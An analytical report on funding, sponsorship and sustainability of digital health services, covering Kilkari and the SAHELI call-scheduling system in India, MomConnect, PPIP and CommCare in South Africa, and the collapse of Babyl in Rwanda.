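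### Did the calls change anything?

*The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program* (LeFevre, Shah and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial in four districts of Madhya Pradesh. The researchers recruited 5,095 women who were four to seven months pregnant and had access to a phone, then assigned 2,695 to receive Kilkari and 2,400 to receive no calls. Interviewers questioned the women again after the child's first birthday. Several of the researchers worked for BBC Media Action.

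| Outcome | Kilkari | No calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive breastfeeding for six months (main outcome) | 10.8% | 10.4% | 0.64 |
| Use of modern reversible contraception | 33.7% | 30.0% | 0.007 |
| Sterilisation of either parent since the birth | 12.9% | 14.9% | 0.016 |
| Vaccines due at 10 weeks | 74.8% | 72.0% | 0.048 |
| Full vaccination at 12 months | 41.7% | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| Breastfeeding immediately after birth | 68.3% | 71.7% | 0.027 |

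The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the calls had no effect. Kilkari made no detectable difference to the main outcome. The increase in contraception, mostly condoms, is the most convincing result, although it relies on what women told the interviewers. The vaccination result is much weaker, because the researchers tested dozens of outcomes and about one in twenty would have a p-value below 0.05 by luck alone. Immediate breastfeeding was less common among women who received the calls. The effects may be small partly because 44% of the women changed their SIM card during the study and stopped receiving Kilkari.

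The cost study estimated that the service had saved 13,842 lives across 13 states, 96% of them children's. It used the Lives Saved Tool, a mathematical model that converts changes in health practices into deaths avoided, with the changes in contraception, sterilisation and 10-week vaccination as inputs. This modelled figure assumes that results from four districts hold in 13 states, and it depends partly on the shaky vaccination result. The study's listed inputs do not include the fall in immediate breastfeeding.

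Still, the calls cost so little that even a small health benefit could make them cost-effective. The estimated cost per life saved was $392 in 2018, down from $953 in 2016. If the calls saved only a fifth as many lives as estimated, the 2018 figure would be about $1,960, just below the study's threshold of $1,998, India's yearly economic output per person. The ministry chose to expand Kilkari years before these results were available, so evidence of health effects from a large-scale trial cannot have persuaded it.

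### Machine learning at ARMMAN

ARMMAN has its own service, mMitra, which also sends recorded messages to mothers. About 22% of the women drop out within three months. Health workers can phone women to encourage them to keep listening, but there are far more women than the staff can call. In *Decisions and Deployment*, Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) describe SAHELI, a machine-learning system that ARMMAN and researchers at Google and Harvard built to choose whom to call each week.

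SAHELI models the choice of whom to call as a *restless multi-armed bandit*, a standard mathematical model for dividing a limited resource among many people whose situation keeps changing whether or not they receive it. A woman counts as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. A model uses her age, education, income and other registration details to predict how likely she is to become or stay engaged if she gets a phone call and if she doesn't. The system turns these predictions into a priority score, the *Whittle index*, which is the smallest bonus for not calling her that would make calling and not calling equally attractive.

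Suppose a call would raise one woman's chance of listening next week from 80% to 85%, and another's from 20% to 50%. The second woman will generally score higher because her chance would rise more. A woman who will almost certainly ignore the call scores low, however little she listens.

In the first trial, which followed 23,003 women for seven weeks, this method reduced the loss of listening by 32% compared with making no calls (p = 0.044). Calling women in simple rotation reduced it by only 5%, which could easily be chance. A second trial put 3,000 women in each of three groups and compared the original method with a newer one. For the newer method, the researchers trained the model to produce good call lists rather than accurate predictions. It reduced the loss by 31% and the original method by 10%, so the size of the benefit seems to vary a good deal between trials. Under the newer method,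 1,800 calls preserved about 560 weeks of listening, or one week for roughly every three calls.

To check whether better listening improved health, the researchers interviewed 1,554 women after they had given birth. They compared women whom SAHELI had selected and health workers had called with similar women who got no call. Among those called, 31% were still taking calcium tablets, against 24% of the others (p = 0.041), and more of them knew their baby's birth weight. For iron tablets, the figures were 28% and 23%. Verma and colleagues and *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) both present the iron result as statistically significant, but the 2026 account gives a p-value of 0.098, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

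SAHELI went into regular use in April 2022 and served more than 350,000 mothers before the project ended in the summer of 2025. Verma and colleagues do not say who paid for it or whether ARMMAN kept using it, so it is unknown whether SAHELI outlasted its first funding. Because Google DeepMind and Harvard employed many of the researchers, much of the cost probably never appeared in ARMMAN's budget.

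Researchers have used machine learning on Kilkari itself to try to make up for one of the budget cuts. Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Call*, tried to learn when each woman was likely to answer, while keeping calls spread over the day. Kilkari redials up to nine times a week, and in the Madhya Pradesh trial it took an average of seven attempts to reach the poorest families, compared with four for better-off ones. The new method divides the day into seven slots and pools the call records of many women, assuming that they share a few common patterns. Pooling is needed because there is so little data on each woman. The researchers estimated that calling each woman in the slot that had worked best for her so far would have done slightly worse than calling at random.

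They tested the method in two districts of Odisha in early 2025, with about 6,500 women in each group and two weeks of learned call times. Women called at learned times answered 46.3% of calls, compared with 44.8% for women called at random times. The paper also reports a 5.8% relative gain, but that figure excludes women who answered nearly every call or hardly any. Across all the women, the improvement means about 3% fewer attempts for each answered call. That is worthwhile on a service this size if the software costs almost nothing to run, but the paper gives no running cost.

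Low-tech methods can also raise listening. *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program* (2024) looks back at two small campaigns in Odisha in 2023. Listening rose 16% after visits from community health workers and 5% after automated reminder calls. The visits would be much harder to pay for nationwide.

### Who pays, and what changed in 2026

Kilkari kept growing after the handover. It had 3 million active subscribers in 2023, according to *Analyzing and Predicting Low-Listenership Trends in a Large-Scale Mobile Health Program* (2023). The ministry later extended its agreement with ARMMAN. The often-quoted total of almost 78 million women and children by July 2026 counts everyone the service has ever reached, so it is a poor measure of how many were listening at any one time.

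The ministry hosts Kilkari centrally for all the states, according to a report by ThePrint, apparently so that states do not have to invest in the technology. This suggests that public money helps support the service. ARMMAN also spent a total of $7.2 million in the year to March 2026, according to its *Quarterly Impact Report* (2026). The report does not separate Kilkari from the organisation's other programmes or name the funders, so the split between public money and donations is unclear.

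In early 2026 the service still looked set to expand. ARMMAN launched a WhatsApp version in four states and was connecting Kilkari to JANANI, the upgraded national register of mothers and children. The ministry officially launched JANANI in May with 13.4 million people already registered, according to News On AIR's *Health Ministry launches JANANI digital platform for maternal and child healthcare* (2026). Better records could fix the weakness that had kept most pregnant women out of Kilkari.

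But ARMMAN, which had run the service since 2019, stopped in July 2026, according to *Kilkari*, its online summary of the programme. The summary gives no reason and does not mention a successor. The ministry may have taken over the daily work, hired another operator or stopped the calls. It still works with ARMMAN, which now helps health facilities enter complete and timely data in JANANI.

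## South Africa: three digital health tools with three kinds of sponsor

Kilkari's expansion depended on one national ministry. In South Africa, several digital health tools spread nationally, or were about to, under the National Department of Health, but their sponsors were very different. Hospital clinicians built and promoted two programs for reviewing deaths. A health minister asked for a messaging service for mothers. PEPFAR, the US government's global HIV programme, strongly influenced the choice of an app for community health workers.

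In *Multiple pathways to scaling up and sustainability* (2021), Swartz, LeFevre and colleagues compared these cases through 32 interviews of about 90 minutes each. Fourteen interviewees worked for the government or advised it, nine worked for technology companies, and the rest came from universities, donors and non-profits. The researchers adapted NASSS, a framework that Trisha Greenhalgh and others developed to explain why health services adopt, spread or abandon technologies. They sorted the interview answers under four headings: why people valued the tool, who promoted and paid for it, how the technology worked, and what the surrounding health service was like.

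None of the tools was an AI system at the time.

| Tool | Main backer | Who paid to run it | Reach when the study took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPIP and Child PIP | Senior clinicians | Hospitals, mostly through staff time | Hospitals across the country |
| MomConnect | The health minister | Donors, with the department supplying staff | Over 95% of public clinics |
| CommCare | PEPFAR | PEPFAR | Chosen but not yet in use |

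### PPIP and Child PIP: clinicians without a budget

When a baby or child dies in hospital, staff can audit the case to find out what might have prevented the death. The Perinatal Problem Identification Programme (PPIP) covers deaths around the time of birth, and the Child Healthcare Problem Identification Programme (Child PIP) covers older children. Staff enter the findings into software that graphs them. Clinicians liked this because it gave them evidence when they asked managers for equipment or better services.

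PPIP's software dates from 1995. Its leading champion was a senior obstetrician who also advised the World Health Organization and had the standing to find resources and bring people together for yearly meetings. Paediatricians did the same for Child PIP, with an informal oversight group in five provinces. Small grants helped with the original development and the meetings, but Swartz and colleagues found that donors and technology companies played no significant part in spreading either program.

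The hospitals supplied nearly everything else from what they already had. Doctors, nurses and clerks entered the data, and clinicians could use their own computers if the hospital couldn't replace a broken or stolen one. Some provinces later created full-time posts for Child PIP coordinators. The national department endorsed PPIP in 2012, seventeen years after the first software, and Child PIP in 2017. Its plan for 2012–2016 made reviews of these deaths mandatory, long after clinicians had started using PPIP.

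PPIP does not fit well with the theory that a project needs a sponsor and a budget to survive. For most of its life it had no committed national sponsor and very little money of its own, yet it lasted more than twenty years. I think it most likely survived because it needed so little cash. Its largest running cost was the time of staff whom the health service already paid, so the ministry received no separate bill for it.

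The time required is still a burden on staff. One interviewee described a single junior doctor who was looking after 30 desperately sick children and was also supposed to audit the deaths.

The lack of a budget affected the things that did need cash. Users found the software slow and outdated. An upgrade of Child PIP began in 2019, but PPIP was still waiting for one at the time of the interviews. One interviewee said that storing the data online would have been "a hell of a cost". Neither program exchanged data with DHIS2, the national health information system, so the country had two parallel systems for reporting deaths. The national meetings, which kept people motivated, might end without outside money.

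### MomConnect: a minister with donors' money

MomConnect sends pregnant women and new mothers free health messages and lets them ask a helpdesk questions. It began in August 2014, after the health minister, Aaron Motsoaledi, saw a small text-message pilot and asked senior officials for a national service. One official told Swartz and colleagues that the decision was based on "gut feel" rather than evidence. Another regretted that nobody had asked women what they wanted.

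The minister's wish to reach every mother made the service expensive. An earlier programme, MAMA South Africa, had reached 600,000 people through a mobile website, but a quarter of the population had phones too basic to open it. MomConnect therefore used text messages and registered women through USSD, the simple menus that open on any phone when someone dials a short code. Joanne Peter of Johnson & Johnson, one of the main donors, wrote in *Achieving scale, sustainability and impact* (2018) that each text message has a fixed price, so a larger service gets no cheaper per message.

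The minister could grant access to public clinics but had much less power over phone companies. Ministerial letters about the high prices had no effect at first, and a donor eventually negotiated a reduction.

*Digital health in South Africa* (Pillay and Motsoaledi, 2018) reports that by December 2017 MomConnect had registered over 1.7 million women and covered more than 60% of those attending public antenatal clinics. These are the sponsors' own figures. About a quarter of attempted registrations failed, and busy clinic staff often wrote women's details on paper and entered them later in a batch. A conference report, *Digital Health Africa (DHA 2025)*, cites surveys from rural Limpopo in which local use was still fragile and depended heavily on individual health workers.

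The service outlasted Motsoaledi's first term as minister. Swartz and colleagues attribute this partly to a deputy director-general, one of the department's most senior officials, who assigned a full-time adviser to run a MomConnect task team. Both stayed while ministers changed, and the deputy director-general received a weekly email with registration numbers and complaints. (Motsoaledi was back as minister by the time of his *Health Dept Budget Vote 2025/26* speech.)

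Despite staff continuity, MomConnect still lacked secure funding. PEPFAR, the US Agency for International Development (USAID), Johnson & Johnson, UNICEF and several other organisations funded its growth. South Africa's treasury wanted evidence of cost-effectiveness before committing long-term money, but political will had let the department expand the service nationally without that evidence. The expansion probably also made the evidence harder to collect, because once nearly every public clinic offered the service, there were few similar women without it to use as a comparison group.

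The evidence for MomConnect is thinner than its publicity suggests. ITU's *MomConnect*, a 2026 project entry on the UN telecommunications agency's website, presents 96% antenatal attendance among users, against 76% nationally, as evidence from randomised trials. But the South African National Department of Health's *What is MomConnect?* shows that the 96% comes from a survey of users and the 76% from a national figure for 2016. Clinics usually register women at their first antenatal visit, so women who never attend are missing from the 96%. The same page reports that MomConnect raised breastfeeding by 17% among first-time mothers and by 10% among young mothers, with a p-value of 0.07. This result is suggestive, but a treasury official could reasonably ask for more evidence.

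### CommCare: a donor's choice

In 2017 the department published a new strategy for community health workers, who visit people at home, and wanted an electronic replacement for their paper records. With donor support, it commissioned a review of the available software. CommCare, a commercial app for recording visits and guiding health workers through them, had little history in South Africa, and less than two local alternatives, Aita.Health and Catch & Match. But it had worked at scale in other countries where PEPFAR paid for HIV services, and its developers could deploy it quickly, which mattered because time was short.

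The department approved the choice and hoped that 57,000 health workers would be using the app by early 2020, starting in 27 districts and later covering all 52. When Swartz and colleagues did their interviews, nobody was using it yet under the national plan. One adviser to the government had heard a figure of about 7,000 workers and wanted to know where the pilot was.

PEPFAR and the department also wanted different things. The department asked for an app that covered all the conditions community health workers deal with, while PEPFAR had to show the US Congress that it was spending HIV money on HIV. One interviewee described having to "do this dance" between the two.

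CommCare charges a monthly or yearly fee, and more if its developers have to adapt the app. PEPFAR was paying through a non-profit it already worked with, but a funder told the researchers that they had no idea where money would come from after the following September. Governments in other countries had insisted that their own staff learn to change the app without the company's help, but South Africa had not. Devices were another cost. An academic predicted that if the department handed out 57,000 tablets, several thousand would be lost or stolen within weeks and a few thousand more would break.

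Swartz and colleagues found that the department did little to support the rollout after the selection, so its signature is weak evidence of sponsorship. The rollout had nothing like MomConnect's task team. The developers had not yet been able to talk to the health workers, and provincial managers faced several competing apps. I doubt anyone in 2019 could have said clearly who in government would request a budget line for CommCare.

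### After the US aid cuts

In January 2025 the US froze foreign aid and cancelled USAID grants in South Africa. PEPFAR's support for HIV and tuberculosis work there was about $440 million for the US financial year that began in October 2024, according to explain.co.za. Semafor reported that a 75% cut left $115 million in stopgap funding until March 2026. In June 2026 it reported that the US was withdrawing the programme from the country. South Africa's health department said it had received no formal notice but had long been working on a "self-reliance plan", according to SAnews' *Plans in place to minimise impact of potential funding withdrawal* (2026).

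PBS reported that the cuts disrupted HIV programmes in 27 districts. CommCare's first phase was also meant to cover 27 districts with PEPFAR money, so these may well be the same ones. It is unclear how far the app had spread when the cuts came.

MomConnect kept running. USAID and PEPFAR had both helped to pay for it, but it is unclear how much of its funding still came from them in 2025, and therefore how much it lost. Reach Digital Health, the South African non-profit that operates the service, reports 422,000 monthly users in *AI-Powered Personalisation at Scale* (2026) and 280,000 in the ITU entry. The difference could reflect a real fall in users or a different way of counting.

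The department now pays part of the cost by employing the healthcare providers who answer the helpdesk, according to The Agency Fund. Private donors fill funding gaps and pay for technical upgrades. The operator has received some money with few conditions, including a $2.25 million award from the Skoll Foundation in 2023 that NPR's *A robot answers questions about health* describes as unrestricted. Johnson & Johnson still funds Reach, but Reach Digital Health's *Building a Healthier Future* lists the company's current support under a programme for health workers' wellbeing.

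The service still did not have full public funding in 2026. Peter wrote in 2018 that public money had been "committed" to take over the funding of registration, messaging and the helpdesk. The 2026 ITU entry described a phased handover as under way, with the treasury eventually paying.

The sums look small. The ITU entry lists maintenance at about $0.38 per user per year, which comes to roughly $106,000 if "user" means someone active in a given month, or $2 million if it means all 5.2 million women the service has ever reached. Even the larger amount is less than half a percent of PEPFAR's support for 2024–25. The $0.38 figure may leave out the helpdesk staff or some of the message charges. If it doesn't, the missing evidence or a slow handover explains the eight-year wait better than a shortage of money does.

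### AI on the helpdesk

MomConnect has also added AI tools, which the government will inherit with the rest of the service. After the service moved to WhatsApp, women began sending more than 1,000 questions a day. To handle them, Reach and the research organisation IDinsight built Ask-A-Question, with support from Google. A language model interprets each question, including misspellings and slang, and matches it to an existing answer. It can ask the woman to clarify, and it passes seemingly urgent messages to a person. MomConnect separately added a symptom checker from the company Ada Health.

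Reach Digital Health's *The Power of Dialogue* reports that Ask-A-Question had handled over 880,000 questions by 2025, while the operator's abstract gives a figure of over 600,000 by May of that year. Ask-A-Question found the right standard answer 83% of the time and was 85% accurate at detecting urgency.

The second figure, for overall accuracy, doesn't show how many urgent messages the system misses, which is what matters for safety. About 100,000 urgent questions had needed a person by May 2025. If the total was 600,000, that is around one in six, and a system that never marked anything as urgent would have been right about 83% of the time.

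Reach has not published what the AI costs to run. The code is open source, but the computing still costs money. At a hypothetical price of one cent a question, 1,000 questions a day would cost $3,650 a year. Checking the answers and finding missed emergencies would probably cost far more, because that takes trained staff. The department already pays the staff who receive the urgent questions.

### What each backer could and couldn't do

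The clinicians behind PPIP could persuade colleagues to use it because they did the same work and could show them how its graphs were useful. But they couldn't easily get the software replaced. Sponsorship of this kind can work for a cheap tool, but it is a poor fit for any tool with monthly bills.

Motsoaledi could put MomConnect into almost every public clinic, and his interest also attracted donor money. One donor told Swartz and colleagues that most donors dream of a project the government will eventually own. But a minister who can raise donor money has less reason to press the treasury for public money, at least until the donors leave. PEPFAR could pay for CommCare and start it quickly, but it couldn't supply an official who would defend the app once the money stopped. CommCare seems the most exposed of the three to a funding cut, since MomConnect at least had department staff whose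 job was to keep it going.

Swartz and colleagues conclude that leaders who recognise a tool's value and advocate for it are a key driver of scale. The MomConnect case supports this fairly well, because the minister asked for the service before it existed, so the evidence of his support doesn't depend on its later success. The PPIP case also supports it if a determined obstetrician counts as a leader.

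That breadth is a problem, though, because if a clinician's persistence, a minister's request and a donor's preference all count as leadership, it is hard to imagine a national project without it.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. The researchers picked tools that had reached national scale or were expected to, partly on the department's recommendation, so they had no failures to compare them with. If 80 of 100 projects have strong leaders, and one in ten projects reaches national scale regardless of leadership, then eight of the ten successes will have strong leaders. Interviews about those ten will make leadership look essential even though it made no difference. The researchers also acknowledge that some interviewees were advocates for the programmes and that all of them were relying on memory.

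In 2wT, a South African service, nurses follow up men by text message after circumcision. *Strengthening evidence for text-based telehealth in post-operative care* notes that MomConnect went national without rigorous evidence of impact, while 2wT lacks the strong government support that MomConnect has. 2wT also lacks MomConnect's funding and publicity, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of a sponsor from the effect of money.

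Following every project a single sponsor backed would be more informative. The same department launched NurseConnect, a sister service for nurses and midwives, in 2016, and it had over 23,000 users by July 2018, according to *The MomConnect Nurses and Midwives Support Platform (NurseConnect)*. A list of every project the department backed, with the date each one stopped, would give a rough failure rate for tools that a department willingly supports.

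## Babyl in Rwanda: a ten-year government agreement that did not save the service

Babyl was a Rwandan service that let patients consult a nurse or doctor by phone. Rwanda's national health insurance paid for consultations, so Babyl had the public payer that MomConnect was still waiting for in 2026. Babyl closed in September 2023, three and a half years into a ten-year agreement with the government, after its British parent company, Babylon Health, ran out of money.

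### A doctor on any phone

Babylon started in 2013 and expanded to Rwanda, its first market outside Britain, in 2016 with support from the Gates Foundation. It shortened its name to Babyl there because many Rwandans are devout Christians and knew Babylon as a place of evil in the Bible, according to Amref's *A digital health service in Rwanda enables patients in remote areas* (2019).

Only about one Rwandan in ten had a smartphone, so Babyl had to work on basic phones. The patient dialled a short code, registered with a national ID number and booked an appointment. A nurse called back to ask about symptoms, and then a doctor or senior nurse held the consultation or referred the patient to a clinic. The software checked the patient's insurance and collected any fee by mobile money, according to Telemedicine ABC's *Building Equitable, Nationwide Healthcare in Rwanda*, written by members of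 the former team who now sell similar systems.

If the patient needed medicine or a test, Babyl sent a code by text message. The patient took this code to a partner pharmacy or laboratory, often inside a public health centre, where a Babyl agent used it to arrange the medicine or test (Steiny Wellsjo, Gertler and colleagues, 2025, *The Medium Matters*). A phone consultation could still end with a trip to a health centre that Babyl did not run.

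### What the AI did

In Britain, Babylon was known for an AI system that asked patients about their symptoms. In Rwanda it started with nurses and added AI later. Lovell reports in *Babylon launches AI-powered triage tool in Rwanda* that call-centre nurses began using the tool in 2021 for triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care and what kind. The tool collected information about symptoms and helped the nurse decide where to send the patient. If the nurse sent the patient to a doctor, the doctor received the same information. Babylon had adapted the tool to the local language and to the diseases common in Rwanda.

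A second Gates Foundation grant paid for triage tools in public health centres, according to Lovell's *British health tech firm Babylon to help digitise Rwanda's overburdened health centres*. The tools were meant to move urgent patients to the front of the queue and connect suitable ones to a clinician by phone. Telemedicine ABC's *Our Work Driving Efficiency in Rwandan Health Centers* estimates more than 2 million patient interactions at tablet kiosks and five minutes saved per visit. These estimates come from the former team, and there seems to be no independent count.

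For most of the time it operated, Babyl was mainly a phone service staffed by people. The World Economic Forum used its triage tool to test the Forum's rules for medical chatbots. The trial covered safety, accountability and transparency, according to HTN's *Report on chatbot triage tool in Rwanda released* (2022). But much of the resulting report, the Forum's *Chatbots RESET Framework*, consists of questions and answers with the company, so it is weak evidence of how often the AI was right.

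### How many people used it

Counts of Babyl's users and consultations differ, partly because they were taken at different times. The figures below come, in order, from Amref, the Rwanda Development Board's *Government of Rwanda, Babyl partner to provide digital healthcare to all Rwandans* (2020), Transform Health's *Digital-First Integrated Care*, The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023) and Telemedicine ABC.

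| Date | Registered users | Consultations so far |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 2 million | Not given |
| March 2020 | Over 2 million | Over 1 million |
| 2021 | Over 2 million | Over 1.3 million |
| August 2023 | 2.4 million | Over 3.5 million |
| 2016–2023, former team's count | 2.8 million | 4.5 million |

Registration figures overstate how many people used Babyl. *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda*, a 2026 study by Furere, Absolomon and colleagues, reports that only about half of the 2 million people registered by August 2020 had used the service to seek care. It also reports that Babyl reached 450 of Rwanda's 510 primary health facilities.

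The daily figures also need caution, because they are higher than the totals imply. INSEAD's *Harnessing AI for Healthcare in Rwanda* gives an average of 4,200 consultations a day in June 2021, and Transform Health gives more than 5,000 later that year. But the total rose from 1 million consultations in March 2020 to 3.5 million in August 2023, an average of only about 2,300 a day, assuming a six-day week. The former team's higher total implies about 3,200. Either way, the service was large, with over 600 staff by 2023. Steiny Wellsjo and colleagues estimate that it handled almost a tenth of the country's outpatient consultations in 2022–23.

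### The agreement and the insurer's price

Most Rwandans belong to Mutuelle de Santé, a subsidised community health insurance scheme managed by the Rwanda Social Security Board, a public body. By 2019 Babyl already had an agreement with the health ministry and the scheme. According to Amref's article, insurance payments and a registration fee of 200 francs (about 20 US cents) covered Babyl's costs, and the poorest 16% of patients paid no fee. However, the article relies heavily on Babyl's medical director, and the company also had foundation grants.

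The ten-year agreement followed in March 2020. The health minister, Daniel Ngamije, and the insurer's deputy head publicly praised it. Postelnicu, in *Babylon inks 10-year partnership with Rwandan government*, reports that the community scheme would pay for every appointment. According to Transform Health, a law on public-private partnerships made the contract possible, and the insurer signed a separate agreement to give its members access to the medicines and tests Babyl ordered. Rwanda had a different health minister by the time Babylon failed in 2023, so the agreement had at least outlasted Ngamije's term.

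The price the insurer paid per consultation does not appear to be public. Transform Health's 2021 case study recommends rules for setting telemedicine tariffs, which suggests that the price was not yet settled. The insurer had paid other providers a fee for each service since 2015, according to RESYST (2019). For comparison, the median insured primary care visit costs about $1, according to *Data-Driven Approach to Capitation Reform in Rwanda* (Olaniyi, Kalisa and colleagues, 2025).

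If Babyl had also received $1 per consultation and handled 4,000 a day, six days a week, it would have earned about $1.25 million a year. Divided among 600 staff, that is about $173 a month each, with nothing left for phone calls, software or rent. The staff included doctors and software developers, and Babyl's clinicians earned more than those in health centres. Many of them worked part-time, which would have lowered the wage bill, but $1 a call would probably still not have covered the costs.

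The insurer may have paid more. It might even have been sensible to, if phone consultations saved money on tests and drugs.

### Good care, with a weak link at the health centre

Steiny Wellsjo and colleagues tested the quality of care using 131 trained actors who pretended to have malaria or a common cold. Between June 2022 and February 2023, the actors made 1,071 calls to Babyl and 1,461 visits to 81 health facilities. They used the same scripts for both, which avoids the common problem that people who choose to phone may be less ill than people who go to a clinic.

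For malaria, correct care meant ordering a malaria test, and Babyl did this as often as the clinics. For colds, it meant ordering no unnecessary drugs or tests, and Babyl did so roughly three times as often as the clinics, a difference of almost 30 percentage points. Its consultations were about 30% shorter, and the actors waited over an hour less. They also paid about 20% less for malaria and 40% less for colds.

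Some actors asked for an antibiotic they did not need. In person, asking raised the chance of getting it by 18 percentage points for malaria and 7 for colds. Asking by phone made no difference, and clinicians who worked both in person and by phone said they felt less pressure to agree over the phone. The study covers only two simple illnesses, and for a cold, doing less counts as better care. Even with these limits, the results make it hard to argue that Babyl closed because its consultations were bad.

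Collecting the medicine was harder. After 24% of the calls, the actors could not find a Babyl agent at the health facility, and staff there often encouraged them to have a second consultation in person. The health service could then pay for two consultations instead of one. Real patients may have given up sooner than the actors did.

Furere and colleagues describe the same weakness. They held 20 group discussions with 160 people, including some who had stopped using Babyl or never registered, and interviewed 32 health workers, managers and Babyl agents around 12 health centres. Health workers could not see Babyl's consultation records. "We don't know what the doctor prescribed or why patients were referred," one said. Medicines were sometimes out of stock when patients arrived. Babyl ran separately from the health centres, and managers did not know who was accountable when something went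 wrong.

Five of the 12 centres had no agent, all of them rural. The researchers had chosen centres partly by whether they had an agent, so the proportion is not a national estimate. The absence mattered a lot to older people, since all 12 participants over 50 needed an agent's help to register.

### How Babylon collapsed

By 2022 Babylon's main business was in the United States, where insurers paid it a fixed amount per member and it covered the members' medical costs. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *BABYLON HOLDINGS LTD* (2023), a copy of part of the company's annual report, these contracts brought in $1,026 million that year, while medical claims cost $1,017 million. That left less than one cent of each dollar for staff, software and everything else. The company's operating loss grew from $201 million in 2020 to $370 million in 2022.

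Rwanda was a tiny part of Babylon's business. The hypothetical $1.25 million a year from the insurer would have been about 0.1% of the company's revenue, and Babylon was losing that much roughly every 30 hours.

The end came over a few months in 2023:

- In March, Babylon published its results for 2022. It said it expected to stay focused on growth in the US.
- At the end of June, the New York Stock Exchange suspended trading in its shares and delisted the company.
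- That summer Babylon pursued a rescue in which AlbaCore Capital, one of its creditors, would take it private and combine it with MindMaze, a Swiss digital therapy company. The plan involved putting the British parent into administration, a form of insolvency procedure, according to Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health to go private with AlbaCore in planned ‘Take Private Proposal’*.
- In August the deal fell through and Babylon closed its US operations.
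- On 7 August Rwanda's health minister, Sabin Nsanzimana, met Babyl's managing director, Shivon Byamukama, to draw up a contingency plan. Two weeks later The EastAfrican reported that Babyl was still seeing patients six days a week and looking for investors, either to stand alone or to join another organisation.
- Around 7 September Babyl stopped, according to a former employee quoted by allAfrica. The ministry said it was still in talks and told people to go to their nearest health facility.

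So the ministry had about a month between the contingency meeting and the halt, far too little time to add a new item to a public budget.

Some accounts of how the service ended are inconsistent. Furere and colleagues write that it halted "for system redesign", although they also call this a closure. The redesign was more likely a response to the collapse than the reason for it. Steiny Wellsjo and colleagues state in a footnote that a Rwandan company, Irembo, took over Babyl's operations in 2023, and they put Babyl's share of outpatient consultations at 25% in 2024. That is very hard to reconcile with the other reports. Irembo may have taken over the software or some of the staff without keeping the national service open.

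### Why it stopped, and why nobody rescued it

Vota (2025), who runs the website ICTworks, argues in *Babyl Paradox* that a good service with government backing closed because of decisions its parent company made in London. *Evaluating the digital health technology landscape in sub-Saharan Africa*, a scholarly review, attributes the closure to the parent's finances and describes Babyl as providing up to 4,000 consultations a day as of July 2023. The timing supports Vota's account, because if poor integration had been the main problem, use should have declined before the service closed.

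Furere and colleagues put more weight on problems in Rwanda. They conclude that weak integration, dependence on donors and poor support for users contributed to the closure. But their interviews ended in January 2023, eight months before the halt, and nobody they spoke to knew it was coming. The interviews can show what was wrong with the service, but they cannot show that those faults closed it. The study also contains no accounts to support the description "donor-dependent", and over 80% of Babyl's clients belonged to the community insurance scheme. (One of its authors works for the insurer and another for Irembo, so they may know more about the money than the paper reports.)

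The problems in Rwanda matter more for what happened next, when Byamukama looked for a new owner and apparently failed to find one. If the insurer's payments had comfortably covered Babyl's costs, a new owner could have taken over a working business with millions of registered users. Mark Mugarura, who seems to have worked for Babyl, blamed Babylon's debts in a reply to Vota, but added that telemedicine is very hard to sustain financially without attracting middle-income customers. Vota answered that governments should pay for people who can't afford it.

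Better integration might have helped too. Sands of the Global Fund, in an essay that cites Rwanda as a good example, argues that standalone products cost more and fragment a country's capacity. A ministry whose own nurses relied on Babyl's records every day would have had a stronger reason to find emergency money. But a month is a short time to sell even a profitable company, especially if an insolvent parent owns the software.

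Most likely, Babylon's failure stopped the service and uncertain finances in Rwanda made it hard to restart. Without the price per consultation, it is impossible to say how much those finances mattered.

Babyl does not fit easily with the idea that a sponsor and running costs decide whether a project survives. The Rwandan government signed a ten-year contract, and a public insurer paid for consultations, but Rwanda lacked another organisation that could run the service. In India, by contrast, Kilkari's team had secured software licences that could pass to the government, and ARMMAN was available to do the daily work.

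### Contract terms that might have protected it

The government's announcement of the agreement lists its benefits for patients and does not mention what would happen if Babylon failed. The contract itself may have dealt with this. If so, the terms were not strong enough to keep the phones answered. Several kinds of protection could have made a difference:

- A cash reserve in a Rwandan account that the parent could not touch. If the service cost $3 million a year to run (an invented figure), six months' reserve would be $1.5 million. Babylon had raised $550 million from investors in 2019, so it could have afforded this when it signed. A guarantee from the parent would have been worthless, because the parent was the part that failed.
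- A *step-in right*, which lets the government or insurer run the service for a time with the existing staff, equipment and phone number.
- *Software escrow*, in which a neutral third party holds a copy of the code and releases it if the supplier fails. The code alone is not much use without the hosting accounts, the instructions and a licence that survives insolvency. For the AI tool, the deposit would also need the model and its medical data. Somebody should try to restart the system from the deposit once a year, since an untested copy may not work.
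- Regular copies of patient records, in a format that the ministry's own systems can read. This would also have helped the health workers who could not see what Babyl had prescribed.
- Early warnings tied to the parent's finances, such as large losses or a delisting. Courts in some countries will not enforce a term that takes effect only when a company becomes insolvent, so the trigger has to come earlier. A trigger based on the results published in March 2023 would have given the ministry almost six months to prepare instead of one.

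Rwanda probably had some bargaining power in 2020. A Babylon doctor told the INSEAD event that a big part of the company's story was showing investors its model could work everywhere, including in emerging markets. Rwanda provided that evidence, so the company had reasons beyond the fees to want the agreement. This motive also carried a risk, because a parent company that runs a cheap service partly to impress investors may stop subsidising it once it has other things to show them.

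These terms would have given the ministry time to find a new operator and agree on a price that covered the costs, but they would not have paid for the service permanently.

### After Babyl

The government has since concentrated on its own systems. Mulisa, Mutabazi and colleagues describe the rollout of e-Ubuzima, a national digital health system, after Babyl closed. Resolve to Save Lives' *How Rwanda is delivering better health outcomes with digital tools* describes work with the ministry and health workers to redesign an electronic health record around what nurses need. By September 2026, electronic records linked community health workers, health centres and hospitals, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Yvan Butera, the minister of state for health, said that maternal mortality had fallen 30% in two years and partly credited technology, though many other things affect that figure.

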